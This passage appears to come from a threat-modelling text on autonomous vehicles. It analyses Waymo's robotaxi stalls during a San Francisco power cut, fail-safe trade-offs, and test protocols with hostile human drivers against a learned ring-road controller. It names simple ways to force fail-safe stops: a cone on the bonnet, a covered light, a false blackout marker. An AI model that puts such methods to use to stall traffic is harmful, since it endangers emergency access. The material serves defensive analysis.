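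2. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
3. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number and the answers slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions and added to the congestion.
4. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and hurried to park or recall the cars.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. Evidently, a safeguard can become a hazard just because the fleet grows and nobody recalculates the load.

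Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, but only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so many cars must have stopped more than once. If the filing is accurate, two reports are wrong to give more than 1,500 stalled taxis: *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page by the city's transport authority (SFCTA), and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) correctly reports the figure as stops. Some stops had causes other than the outage, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

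The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative as saying that cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFCTA reports at least three. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and the others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher also spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for such calls. The power cut had filled that queue as well.

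Outside experts mostly blamed the organisation around the cars. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, is more critical of the design. It argues that pausing in a live lane is too poor a fallback for a car that its maker describes as fully able to drive itself. Smith also noticed that some taxis were blocking others. The order in which staff answer requests then matters, because helping a car at the back of a jam achieves nothing until the one at the front has moved. Smith offered his explanations of the delays as speculation.

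Waymo has since set up an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to send these requests. This removes most of the requests, but the cars then depend on the marker being correct. If someone marked a region falsely, cars there would cross dark junctions without the check, perhaps where a single signal had failed and the cross traffic still had a green light. The threat model should list everyone who can set the marker.

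### When stopping is the hazard

A machine should stop if going on is likely to do more harm than standing still. Let $p$ be the chance that going on causes a crash with harm $H$, and let $S$ be the harm from standing still. Stopping is right when

$$pH>S$$

$S$ rises with the number of other machines that have stopped, and again when an ambulance is behind them. A car that counts only its own delay will therefore stop too readily in a city-wide emergency. Engineers can easily miss this and treat $S$ as small and constant, which it is for one taxi at a quiet junction.

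An attacker who wants to stop traffic only has to raise the machine's estimate of $p$. A traffic cone on the bonnet does this, and so would a covered traffic light. The fail-safe mode then stops the vehicle. No single fallback is safe everywhere. Pulling out of traffic is often better than stopping in the lane, but the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

For each fail-safe mode, the analyst should record who can trigger it, how many machines could enter it together, what they would block, and what they do if nobody answers. Cars on the ring have no room to pull over, so one stopped car stops everyone. If the learned controller fails or receives readings far outside its training, the car could fall back on a simple rule that follows the car ahead at a distance from which it can always brake in time. It would then stop only behind a stationary car. However, it would no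 longer smooth the waves, so a driver who knows how to trigger the fallback could bring them back.

### Tests with real people

Tests with simulated drivers can't show how much a defence burdens people or how people will get round it. A test with real drivers needs both ordinary participants, who try to use the system, and hostile participants, who try to make it fail.

**Recruitment.** The ordinary participants should resemble the eventual users. The maker's own staff know what the machine handles badly and tend to avoid it without noticing. If none of $n$ independent participants encounters a given problem, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about $3/n$. Sixty participants without the problem therefore rule out a rate above about 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300. On the ring, the 20 drivers in a session affect one another, so a session counts as one observation. After 20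 sessions without a collision, the true rate could still be roughly 15% of sessions. Tests of this size can find problems, but they are weak evidence that problems are rare.

**Consent.** Participants need to know the physical risks, what the organisers will record, and that they can leave without losing their pay. They can't know everything beforehand, because drivers who can identify the learned car may treat it differently. The organisers can tell them that some cars and drivers may behave unusually, ask them to agree to that, and explain the rest afterwards. An ethics committee should approve the plan. Passers-by on a public street haven't consented, so hostile tests should take place on a closed track.

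**Varied skill.** The group should include beginners, experts and people who are tired or in a hurry. The organisers should report results separately for each kind of participant, since a good average can hide the fact that beginners find the machine impossible to predict.

Hostile testers should get the knowledge and powers that the threat model gives the attacker, and a bonus for each success. Some should also see what a trained adversary found, because a person who studied one learned to beat the Go program KataGo. Collision attempts should use low speeds and a soft dummy car. The testers should also try their methods with a person driving in place of the learned car. If they stop that person just as often, the weakness is in the single lane, and retraining the controller won't remove it.

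**Repeated sessions.** Participants should return over several weeks, because ordinary drivers may start to exploit a cautious machine or trust it too much, and attackers improve with practice. In randomly chosen sessions, the organisers should switch the defence off without telling anyone, if the closed track makes that safe. Suppose attacks succeed in six of ten sessions without the defence and in two of ten with it. If the defence did nothing, a difference at least that large in its favour would still arise by chance about 8% of the time, so ten sessions of each kind are too few.

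If the system relies on human help, the helpers should take part in the tests too. In at least one session, every machine should send a help request at the same time.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put the following questions to a finished threat model. The answers are for the constructed ring road, with its invented settings.

| Question | Answer for the ring road |
|---|---|
| What does the model protect, and from whom? | Steady traffic without collisions, from one hostile driver, from two who work together, and from whoever supplies or retrains the learned controller. |
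| Who might be missing from the list? | Spectators who step onto the track, and drivers who use cruise control without saying so. Somebody should check the dashboards before each session. |
| How does the analyst know what harmless people do? | So far from a formula, and real drivers accelerate harder than it predicts. The organisers need recordings of the same drivers with no attacker present. |
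| Which errors could an outsider provoke? | Forgetting to switch off cruise control, which a false call to hurry would make more common. |
| Where does a fixed rule make things worse? | The cruise control enlarges a 19-second rhythm by 18%. Its maker could change that in any update. |
| What can an attacker achieve with ordinary moves? | By a rough calculation, he can slow the car ahead of the learned car to about 1.7 m/s without setting off the alarm. |
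| Which messages can make a machine act? | None, because neither machine accepts any. A radio would change this answer. |
| How many innocent people will the detector flag? | About one driver per session at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A flag should lead to a new place in the order and never directly to a ban. |
| What does each defence cost, and who could abuse it? | Drawing lots costs a few minutes and relies on whoever runs the draw. Freezing the learned car's policy stops it adapting and gives an attacker time to study it. |
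| What happens if a machine stops and nobody answers? | All 22 cars stop. The learned car's fallback rule therefore has to work without help from its engineer. |
| Has anyone tested the model with people? | No. The learned car has only driven among simulated people, so the reviewer should withhold approval until closed-track tests with hostile drivers are complete. |
| When does the model need another review? | After a software update to either machine, after any successful attack, and once the drivers have learned to recognise the learned car. |
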